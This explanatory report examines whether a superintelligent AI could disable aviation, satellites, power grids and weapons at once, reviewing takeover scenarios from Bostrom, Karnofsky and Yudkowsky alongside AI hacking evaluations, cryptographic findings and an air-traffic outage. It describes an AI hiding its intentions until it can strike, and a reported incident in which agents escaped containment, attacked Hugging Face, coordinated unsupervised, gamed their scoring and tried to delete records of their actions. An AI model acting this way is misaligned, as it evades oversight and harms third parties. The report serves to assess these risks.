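# Could a superintelligence disable aircraft, satellites, power grids and weapons all at once?

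## What the scenario claims and how it can be tested

The simultaneous-attack scenario is the claim that one AI agent could disable aviation, satellites, power grids and military systems at about the same time. The agent is usually a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In a typical version, the AI secretly breaks into the computers that run these systems over weeks or months. Then, within minutes or hours, airliners crash or cannot take off, satellites stop responding to their operators, cities lose power, and armed forces find that their weapons do not work or are under something else's control. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the claim is a forecast, and no past event can test it as a whole. Its parts are easier to check, because engineers know a good deal about how aircraft, satellites, grids and weapons fail.

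Definitions of superintelligence differ in a way that affects the answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants work on such systems to stop, uses the term in *The Problem* for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. An AI that lost a war against humans would not meet that definition, so the definition settles part of the question without any evidence about power grids or weapons. The definition given earlier in this report covers only thinking, and leaves open how much physical power that thinking would give an AI.

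### Where the picture comes from

Warnings of attacks on most of these targets came before the current debate about AI. In *Cyber War* (2010), Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism chief, and Robert Knake imagined a 15-minute computer attack on the United States. In Energy Skeptic's summary, Defense Department networks collapse, all the electric grids fail, several generators destroy themselves and take up to two years to replace, and satellites for weather, navigation and communications spin out of orbit. A newspaper review on LISNews compared the scenario to a 2007 *Die Hard* film. In a 2012 speech, excerpted in the Atlantic Council's *Panetta on cyber threats to the US*, US defense secretary Leon Panetta used the term "cyber Pearl Harbor" for the result of several simultaneous attacks on infrastructure, combined with a physical attack and disabled military systems.

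The evidence behind these scenarios was thin, and Clarke partly admitted it. When asked on the radio program Fresh Air for a case in which a cyberattack cripples the country, he told listeners to suspend disbelief, since nuclear weapons had never crippled the country either. In a review titled *Clarke and Knake's "Cyberwar"* (2010), a Columbia University computer scientist took the authors seriously but pointed out that there had never been a cyberwar, so nobody really knew what one could do.

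Writers on AI added the timetable. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI that improves itself until it is strongly superintelligent, then goes through a covert preparation phase and an overt implementation phase. In the covert phase, it makes a robust plan and may hide its intentions so that its programmers do not shut it off. By the overt phase, it may be so capable that it no longer needs to hide. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, adds that the AI might start the overt phase by killing the humans to remove opposition.

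The same guide lists hacking among six "superpowers" that Bostrom thinks would help an AI take over. He counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI with the hacking superpower would therefore outmatch every defender by definition, but the definition doesn't show that any AI would have it. Bostrom considers hacked nuclear launches and the disruption of economic, political and military stability, but he thinks a single sudden attack by other means is more likely. The simultaneous-attack scenario roughly combines Clarke's list of targets with the sudden timing Bostrom describes.

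Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed the most extreme version of the timetable. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that losing a conflict with a sufficiently capable AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling dead "within the same second." In his scenario, the deaths are simultaneous because microscopic machines designed by the AI copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and act on a timer. His wider point is that such an AI would become independent of human infrastructure, which leaves it with little need to attack a power grid.

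Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs of merely human ability could defeat humanity through their numbers, without superintelligence. He supposes that training the first such system takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so whoever trained the system could run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is around 6% of the world's working-age population, and the AIs could then earn money to rent hardware for more copies. In his scenario, the AIs behave well until they see a chance to act together. One way they might win is to infiltrate computer systems worldwide until they can "disable or control most others' equipment." He also lists mass-produced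 military hardware and biological weapons, and he leaves open which of these methods, or what mixture, would succeed.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which devotes three chapters to a takeover story. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) retells the story, in which an AI steals a copy of itself, gets access to biology labs, starts a pandemic, becomes a true superintelligence and invents microscopic self-replicating factories. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes the story as one possible scenario, in which the virus seems mild but causes cancers that people then need the AI to cure. Such a plan depends on laboratories and data centers staying open.

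None of these authors makes an infrastructure strike the main weapon, and only Karnofsky gives it a prominent place. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the simultaneous-attack scenario and gives no particular reason to expect crashed airliners. Blacking out the grid would also endanger the AI itself, unless it had its own generators or could spare the parts of the grid that feed its data centers. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI that cannot yet replace humans needs a constant supply of electricity, while humans can live without one.

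### Five claims in one

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, argues that writers mostly describe AI catastrophe in vague terms and that few explain step by step how it would happen. Chin proposes separating the hazard (here, what the AI can do), the event and its consequences, and mapping the steps between them. The simultaneous-attack scenario consists of five claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

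1. The AI gets access. It must get commands into the machines that matter, and these are mostly not office computers. Engineers use the term operational technology for computers that control physical equipment such as breakers, valves and turbines. Some of these sit behind an air gap, a separation from outside networks so complete that no signal gets in unless a person or a device carries it.

2. Access is enough to do serious harm. Reading a power company's email is a long way from wrecking its transformers. This claim needs a separate answer for aircraft, for satellites, for grids and for weapons.

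3. The strikes coincide. Each target has to be ready at the same moment, and no early failure can alert the defenders of the rest.

4. The damage spreads past what the AI hits directly.

5. The result lasts. Repair crews, spare parts and manual operation do not undo the damage before it has served the AI's purpose.

Failures can spread in two ways. In a common-cause failure, many systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or piece of software. If airlines, hospitals and banks all run the same program, one faulty update can stop all of them at once. In a cascading failure, one breakdown causes the next, as when a power cut stops the pumps at a waterworks and a hospital loses its water. Chin draws here on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents." Perrow held that in systems that are both very complex and tightly coupled, with little slack between parts, small failures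 can combine into large ones even when each component seems to work as intended. An attacker could use shared software to make many systems fail at the same time with little extra effort, whereas a cascade follows whatever dependencies exist, at its own speed, and may cut off the attacker's own power.

The full scenario requires all five claims to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 70% chance of being true. If they were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.7^5, or about 17%. They are probably not independent, since an AI that can hide in a grid operator's network is likely to be good at hiding elsewhere too. This would raise the combined chance, but never above 70%. The claims also don't form a strict chain, because the AI could succeed with access to far fewer systems if failures spread very easily.

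### Physics, design and assumption

Each claim faces an obstacle, and the obstacles differ in what it would take to remove them. Physical limits, such as those set by energy, mass, travel time or the absence of any signal path, hold at any level of intelligence. For example, a radio command takes roughly an eighth of a second to reach a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up. That delay hardly hinders an attacker, but other physical limits hinder one more, since a command from a distant computer cannot turn a valve that has no motor and no wire.

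*Resources for Chapter 6* of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists, among the questions the book takes up, the objection that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. Yudkowsky's argument from nanotechnology relies on what he believes is physically possible. The disagreement is about how many of the barriers people rely on are set by the laws of physics.

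Many barriers are design safeguards, which exist because people built or run a system in a certain way. Unlike limits set by the laws of nature, they can be removed. For example, a power company whose crews can operate its breakers by hand loses that safeguard if it lays off the crews. Air gaps are also design safeguards, and they can fail even if their owners keep them in place. The Belfer Center's report of a talk by Clarke mentions a foreign intelligence service hacking a network that was air-gapped from the internet.

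A capability assumption is a premise about what the AI can do that the scenario needs and physics does not settle. The standard example is that the AI stays hidden for months inside networks that belong to many different organizations. Kraus finds such assumptions throughout Yudkowsky and Soares's story, where intelligence agencies that detect the AI's cyberattacks blame human hackers every time. He thinks this is implausible in a world that already has AI that strong, and adds that cheap AI monitors could read a suspect system's outputs and emails for signs of plotting. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* extends the premise to an AI that waits much longer because it does not age, but the AI would then have to stay hidden for all those years. Supporters of the scenario often answer such doubts by saying that a superior mind would find methods nobody has foreseen,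 which is itself a capability assumption.

A barrier is a physical limit if it would hold however intelligent the AI was and however the owners had built or staffed the system. If it depends on what the owners did, it is a design safeguard. If whether it holds depends on how able the AI is, the conclusion rests on an assumption about the AI's capability.

Under this classification, a human who must turn a key is a design safeguard, though people often call it a physical barrier. The only physical part is that code alone cannot rotate a piece of metal. The rest depends on human choices. Engineers decided that the circuit would stay open until the key turns, and could have wired a way around it. Managers decided to keep a person at the post. That person also relies on information from screens, telephones and radios, which an attacker might falsify. Bostrom's list of superpowers includes social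 manipulation, and Karnofsky expects AIs to win human helpers through deception, threats and real promises.

The need for human action may still be a very strong safeguard. Two officers who need separate confirmation before they act are harder to get past than many firewalls. An AI that meant to use them would have to fool both, perhaps at many sites on the same day, without a rehearsal. But the safeguard's strength depends on training and procedure, which can improve or decay.

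### Disruption, coercion, control

An AI attack on infrastructure and weapons could have at least three levels of outcome. Disruption is the temporary loss of services. Coercion is leverage that compels specific acts, such as a government leaving a certain data center alone. Control is lasting power to dictate events. Accounts of AI catastrophe tend to treat disruption as if it amounted to control.

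An attacker can do more damage without moving up this scale. Coercion depends on a threat of worse to come, so an AI that used all its access in one strike would have little left to threaten with. Control requires the AI to stop people from repairing what it broke, or to run things itself, and even a very wide blackout would not guarantee either. Disruption alone could still be catastrophic by Chin's standard, which covers any risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order. A long enough failure of power and communications could do that much harm without giving the AI control of anything.

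Extinction differs from all three because it means that nobody survives anywhere, including people far from any grid or airport, and a strike on infrastructure has no obvious way of killing them. Karnofsky's definition of defeat, that all humans are "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained," covers both extinction and control, so an argument that AI could defeat humanity in his sense does not necessarily show that it could cause extinction. MIRI does mean extinction, and its research leadership puts the chance above 90% if governments do not step in soon. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* why he doubts that killing everyone would be so easy.

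Control could still lead to extinction later, since an AI with lasting power would have no deadline. But it would need something to replace the people it killed. AI Impacts argues that an AI that wiped out the workers who maintain the grid and manufacture chips would destroy the system it depends on. Much of what those workers know isn't written down, and the AI could not be confident of managing without them until it had tested the whole supply chain.

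## Gaining access to many different systems

The rest of the scenario depends on access, because an AI cannot break a machine without getting a command into it. To open a breaker or close a valve over the internet, an attacker needs a network path, an unbroken chain of wires or radio links to the computer that controls the equipment. It also needs a way past the security measures along that path, either a software flaw or a credential such as a password. It has to know the particular installation well enough to tell which of many settings controls the valve. Finally, it must send a command that the equipment will carry out.

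Skill helps most with getting past access controls. A skilled attacker can find software flaws, steal a password or talk someone into giving it away. Skill also helps with sending commands to equipment, since public software libraries exist for many industrial protocols. Learning how a particular installation is set up is harder. Two plants with identical controllers may connect them to different pumps, and some details may exist only on a paper drawing or in an engineer's memory. An AI could work out part of this from the plant's data, but only if the data reaches a computer it can read.

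Even a highly skilled attacker cannot use a network to reach a system that isn't connected to it. But as with any air gap, that isolation lasts only until someone connects a cable or brings in an infected laptop.

The computer at the end of the path is often a programmable logic controller, or PLC, which repeatedly reads the sensors, works out what the equipment should do, and sends the commands. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain that an attacker who gets a PLC to accept a new value may still achieve nothing, because the value may not affect the physical process, the control program may overwrite it, or the effect may fade before it does harm. Different makes of controller can also represent the same pump command differently, one as a named item and another as a numbered slot.

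### Tests on office networks

AI systems became much better at breaking into ordinary computer networks during 2026. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Each AI attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

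In April, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In July, Claude Opus 5 finished in 8 of 10, according to onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*, which takes the figure from Anthropic's documentation. With only ten attempts each, the difference between 6 and 8 could easily be luck. It is more striking that Anthropic had not specifically trained Opus 5 for cyber tasks.

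AISI also tracks how long a task models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The measure is now close to useless for the best models because AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

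Models are especially good at turning a known flaw into a working attack. In a test that Anthropic and Mozilla set up on the Firefox browser, each model had 250 attempts to turn known types of crash into a working exploit. With the usual safeguards off, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 22 attempts, Opus 5 in 131 and Mythos 5 in 221, according to figures that onyxdigital collected. Mythos 5.1, released in September, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). A further version followed in November.

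The same models do less well when they have to combine many techniques in the right order. Mythos 5 solved 47% of the challenges on a test of this skill by the security firm Irregular, and Opus 5 solved about 34%. The scenario depends heavily on such long sequences.

AISI's networks are also easier to attack than real ones because the model starts with access, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. On the other hand, AISI expects that scores would keep rising if it allowed more than 100 million tokens. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which may have inflated some scores. It concluded only that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it is inside.

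Defenders make a large difference. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on various simulated networks, where they succeeded 41–100% of the time without AI defenders and 0–55% of the time with them. In a military scenario with about 15 machines, the defender contained the attacker completely. In a company scenario, the defender tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%, but did not prevent a breach. A smaller model running on the defender's own hardware noticed the attacker there in about 20 minutes, while the larger model took about two hours.

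The outcome of those contests depended mostly on how well the network was set up for monitoring. This is discouraging for infrastructure, because regional utilities and hospitals have long struggled to adopt even standard protections. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), who compared AI agents with humans in the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, want future tests to include active defenders too. They note that such tests cost far more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

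*AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports similar results for attackers. AI systems broke into realistic web applications and moved through company-like networks, but they missed less obvious ways in, varied a lot from run to run, lost track of long operations and left warning signs. A criminal who attacks ten companies still gets paid if only one fails to notice, but an AI preparing a single coordinated strike would have alerted its remaining targets by the second or third failure.

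### Tests on industrial equipment

AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but by May the newer version had done so in 3 of 10 attempts, half its success rate on the office network. The gap may reflect how hard AISI made each network, since the two differ in more than their equipment. The earlier failures don't show that industrial equipment is harder to attack, because Mythos Preview got stuck among the office computers on the way in. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 failed in the same part of the network.

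Zhou and colleagues tested only the last step, in which an attacker who can already reach a controller over the network tries to cause physical harm. They connected four commercial PLCs to four simulated physical processes, and gave AI agents using five families of language models a network connection to the controller and a harmful physical goal. The agents received the controller's address, a description of the process and limited feedback on how it was behaving. They had to find out which protocol the controller used and which of its settings mattered. A run counted as a success only if the harmful condition lasted for a set time. The researchers judged this from independent records, since an agent's account of its own progress may be wrong.

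The agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs (31%), including at least once with every combination of controller and process. In 98 runs, the agent never read a valid value from the controller. In 137 of the other 142, it changed something that affected the process, but it kept up the harmful condition for long enough in only 75. Most failures therefore came either at the start, when the agent was learning to communicate with the controller, or at the end, when it had to make the damage last. The average run took about half an hour.

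These numbers are high for a skill that people often think only specialists have. However, the processes were simulated, and the agents started with a connection that a real attacker would first have to gain. A real plant may also have operators who notice that something is wrong, as well as separate safety equipment that shuts the process down.

A much more capable AI would probably eliminate most of the early failures, because learning an unfamiliar protocol is largely a matter of informed trial and error. The late failures may be harder to eliminate. After their first effective change, agents with a fuller view of the process succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 44% for those that saw less. A more capable AI would make better guesses about what a plant is doing, but it would still need to see the process to be sure.

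As a very rough illustration, an attacker that took over the office network 60% of the time, and then the controller in 31% of those cases, would succeed at about 19% of plants, assuming nobody defended them. That rate is far too low for an attacker that needs most of a country's plants on the same day, though it is enough for one that would accept any plant.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company without being told to. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can exploit software vulnerabilities, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the infrastructure meant to contain them. They reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company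 that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the attack was much larger than it first appeared. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They divided up the work, and some ran experiments that put their own scores at risk because the results might help the group. Some also tried to delete or alter records of their actions.

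According to Defense One's (2026) description of METR's findings, the agents mainly aimed for the highest possible score and spent much of their time trying to trick the scoring system. They do not seem to have been trying to damage anything, and no catastrophic harm resulted. None of the published accounts involves equipment like breakers or valves.

The incident showed that AI agents can find a new flaw in a system built to hold them, and that hundreds of them can work together for days with no human in charge. Both were open to reasonable doubt before July. The incident is weaker evidence that agents can act in secret, because these agents left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read.

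OpenAI's main reassurance is that the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold in the normal ChatGPT setup, with its standard instructions and controls. That is good news about ChatGPT users, but it is less relevant to a simultaneous attack, where the AI has escaped its developer and could run without those instructions. OpenAI's protections against misuse also blocked Hugging Face engineers when they tried to use its tools to understand the break-in, so the engineers turned to a Chinese model with downloadable weights.

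Other incidents in 2026 involved supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that many organizations install. In May, researchers linked OpenAI agents to hundreds of malicious packages on RubyGems, a widely used software library. During an AISI test in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. In later simulations, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. Such attacks are probably the most worrying behavior for anyone who relies on the differences between networks for protection, because a single malicious package can enter thousands of them.

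### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued in June that the best models endangered critical infrastructure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed letting governments block the release of models that failed safety tests. After the Hugging Face attack, he worried in an essay of September 12, 2026, that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet," a large group of hijacked computers under one controller. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would grow as AI improved. His window runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

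Security specialists quickly objected, and Sabin (2026) collected several of their arguments in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify pointed out that the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, which makes a single takeover expensive and nearly impossible. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea far-fetched and complained that people can invent endless plots if they don't have to show how the concept would become reality. Amodei had indeed given few specifics.

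Probably the best objection comes from Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. A swarm of AI agents needs a capable model and a lot of computing power, and Lee called this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." An ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run, because the malicious program is small and the victims pay for the electricity. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can notice and cut it off, and if it uses a model with downloadable weights, someone still has to pay for the computing.

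In mid-2026 AISI found that the best downloadable models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap stays that small, within a year people will be able to run models as good at cyber tasks as today's best closed models on their own machines, where the leading companies can't monitor their use. But AISI cautioned that the result did not show whether downloadable models would match the more recent jumps in ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

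Others answered the objection about different networks. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti added that thousands of agents making merely "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption. These replies make very expensive damage plausible, but they do not justify the word "entire," and neither man explains how the agents would get from a software provider to the controls of a power station.

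A swarm without a company behind it would also need machines to run on, ways to coordinate its copies, and money or stolen accounts to get more computing power. It would have to avoid being shut down while changing its methods as defenders discovered them. The tests above cover only a small part of this. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a group probably sponsored by the Chinese state. AI agents did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets, but humans ran the campaign.

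By late 2025, METR and AISI had found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every seven to eight months. If that trend continues, agents able to work alone for weeks or months against well-defended networks might arrive between 2028 and 2030. This assumes the test tasks resemble real operations, which is doubtful. AISI later estimated a shorter doubling time, which would bring the dates forward.

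Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that supply problems matter much less for software than for physical weapons. A robot weapon that escapes human control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software agents can copy themselves and keep attacking. This is only partly true of AI, because every running copy needs suitable chips and electricity. A hijacked home router can pass on messages but cannot run a large model. Running Karnofsky's 300 million copies would take all the hardware used to train the model. An escaped AI could try to steal computing time in data centers, but the number of data centers is limited and their owners can switch the machines off.

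Dubber and Lazar are more persuasive about where such an agent might come from. They expect governments to build AI agents for cyberwar, direct them at electricity, fuel and water systems, and deploy them before testing them properly. If one of these agents escaped human control, it might already have local knowledge from intelligence agencies that an AI from a commercial laboratory would lack. This could happen without anyone having built a superintelligence. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar thought agents were least capable at the final stage of an attack, where the agent decides for itself how to carry out its mission. Models have since completed whole attacks on undefended test networks, so that judgment needs updating, at least for easy targets.

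Even taking over the internet would not be enough for an AI to disable all of these systems. The AI could reach any equipment with an internet connection, but not equipment behind a real air gap. The takeover would also be hard to miss, and a grid operator who noticed it could disconnect the control network from the office network before the AI reached the control network.

### Shared equipment

Differences between networks protect them less when the networks share weaknesses. In 1988 the Morris worm, an early self-copying program, infected about a tenth of all computers on the internet within a day, partly because many had the same weaknesses. More recently, researchers at the security company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could take over people's WeChat accounts and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything, according to a New York Times report that Sabin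 cites. The worm could spread from phone to phone because the phones all had the same app.

Physical equipment can have the same problem. In October 2026 attackers hit supermarket refrigeration in France and elsewhere, which illustrates how an attacker can reach many sites without breaking into each business separately. Nobody has confirmed that AI played any role, so the attacks are evidence only about the equipment. A US advisory in August 2026 concerned industrial controllers, where the stakes are higher because the same model of controller may run pumps in one place and factory machinery in another.

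When many sites use the same equipment, one way of breaking in can work at many of them, but the attacker may still not know what the equipment controls at each site. A freezer does much the same job in every shop, so someone who understands one installation understands most of them. Two waterworks with identical controllers may still have different pumps, settings and backup systems, so the same command might flood one and have no effect on the other. Shared equipment therefore helps most with large-scale attacks on simple, repetitive systems. For more complicated ones, the AI would have to study each site, though it could run many copies of itself to do this in parallel.

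### Broken cryptography

Most of the barriers described so far protect one system or product, but cryptography uses a few mathematical methods to protect a very large number of systems. Satellites, banks and armed forces rely on authentication, which checks that a command or message comes from the person or machine it appears to come from. They often use digital signatures, which the sender creates with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key.

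The security of a signature depends on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, the public key contains a number *n* that is the product of two large primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from *n* is very hard if *n* is large enough. Anyone who could recover them could work out the secret key and sign messages as its owner.

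An AI that broke a widely used digital signature method could make its commands look genuine to the systems that relied on it, without needing a separate flaw or stolen password for each one. It would still need a path to each system, knowledge of the installation and a way around any other checks. Even so, such a break would be closer to a master key than anything else in this section. Defenders might not notice it, because a well-forged signature passes the same tests as a real one.

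In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that the AI model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the problem. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so a key with half as many bits takes only the square root of the effort to break. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. It was not yet in use, so no working system was at risk.

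In November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring many such keys in bulk. Keys of this length are a legacy technology, which limits the danger, but some remains because industrial equipment often stays in service for decades and its owners may be slow to replace its cryptography.

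Some people had long suspected that the US National Security Agency hid a weakness in widely used standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer family of methods, because the agency never explained where certain starting numbers came from. In October, Anthropic announced that a Claude model had traced the numbers to an ordinary random number generator in under half an hour, which makes a hidden weakness much less likely.

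The most important findings may be ones outsiders cannot examine. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They also say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

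None of the published results breaks a cryptographic method that banks or armed forces now widely depend on. The scenario requires an AI to find such a break and keep it secret, because people can replace a method once they know it has failed. That an AI could find one is an assumption, though a less far-fetched one than it was a year ago. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposes slowing the research and favors careful disclosure, arguing that nobody can count on discoveries staying within one country or a few laboratories. Her argument applies equally to an AI working alone. If defenders find the weakness first, they can start replacing the method before the AI uses it, although equipment that is hard to reach or update would stay exposed for longer.

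## Aircraft and air traffic control

An AI that had broken into the right ground networks could probably stop most flights in a country, because it would only have to make officials doubt that flying is safe. The scenario usually includes airliners crashing too, which would be much harder to cause. The AI would have to overcome both the aircraft's systems and the crew, on hundreds or thousands of flights.

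### Why an airliner stays up without the ground

An airliner needs nothing from the ground to stay in the air. Its wings produce lift as long as it moves forward fast enough, and its engines drive the generators that power its instruments and controls. Its inertial sensors track its position from its own movements, without any outside signal. If the radios fail, the pilots follow standard rules about which route and height to fly, so others can predict where they will be. Collision-avoidance equipment exchanges signals directly with nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend.

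An airliner with no working engines still comes down slowly. A typical one glides about 17 km for every kilometer of height it loses, so from a cruising height of 10.7 km it can travel roughly 180 km in still air. Headwinds and turns shorten that distance, and the pilots still need a runway within reach. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic, glided for about 19 minutes and landed in the Azores. All 306 people on board survived.

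If radar and radio failed everywhere, thousands of aircraft would have to land within hours, before they ran out of fuel, and the greatest danger would be collisions near busy airports. US rules require a domestic airliner to carry enough fuel to reach its destination, fly on to an alternate airport if the weather might require one, and then continue for 45 minutes.

False information from the ground may be more dangerous than losing contact with controllers. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, while some of the controllers' equipment was out of service for maintenance. The controller told one crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb, and they followed the controller. Pilots now have clear instructions to follow the onboard system when the two conflict. This rule would make it harder for an AI imitating controllers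 to cause a collision, though the AI could still confuse crews flying close to the ground.

### Getting at the flight controls

Designers separate the computers that fly an aircraft from those that handle airline business and passenger entertainment. On many older airliners, the data links between flight systems carry signals in one direction only, so even a superintelligence that controlled a receiving device could not send anything back along the same wire. Newer aircraft share more of their networks and rely partly on software to keep the systems apart, so their protection depends partly on how well people wrote and tested that software. When the Boeing 787 introduced such a design, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, set special conditions that required Boeing to protect flight systems from access through the passenger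 network.

Manufacturers also give the same job to computers of different designs, which is called dissimilar redundancy. Three identical computers protect against a broken part but not against a programming mistake, because all three contain the mistake. On the Airbus A320, two types of computer can move the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. The two types have different processors and software written by different teams. The original design also gives the pilots mechanical control of the rudder and the tail's trim, so they can keep some control of the aircraft if every flight computer fails.

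There is little public evidence of how well these protections resist hackers. The leader of a US Department of Homeland Security team told a conference in 2017 that the team had got into systems on a parked Boeing 757 by radio the year before, without help from anyone on board. The details are classified. Boeing, which observed the test, said that nobody had hacked the flight controls. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, wrote in 2020 that it knew of no successful cyberattack on an airliner's flight electronics, but it criticized the FAA for having no guidance that called for independent security testing of new designs. The absence of known attacks is mildly reassuring, but would be more so with more independent testing.

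Auditors have been more critical of ground systems. GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Control Information Security* (2015) found weaknesses that put the uninterrupted operation of air traffic control at "increased and unnecessary risk."

### The ground stop of November 13, 2026

The best recent evidence about a failure on the ground comes from an accident on November 13, 2026, at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. A technician for L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing an old copper connection with fiber. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress an attempt to install the new router on October 21 had failed. The technician did not know that a fault in the main fiber line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the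 change through, and a flood of messages spread along a backup copper line into the rest of the network.

A router installed about three weeks earlier in Amarillo, Texas, then began flooding the network as well. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that older equipment received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Even that low rate, 200 to 250 a second, made radio links and radar feeds unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centers, which direct aircraft at cruising altitude. Several facilities that handle aircraft near airports also had trouble.

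The network failure began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. The FAA stopped departures nationwide from 3:54 to 8:15, according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The FAA says that all of them landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, and urgent medical, police and military flights continued. Figures from the analytics company Cirium in AFAR's *FAA Issues Rare Nationwide Ground Stop* show 827 diversions that day, including 670 flights that returned to their departure airports.

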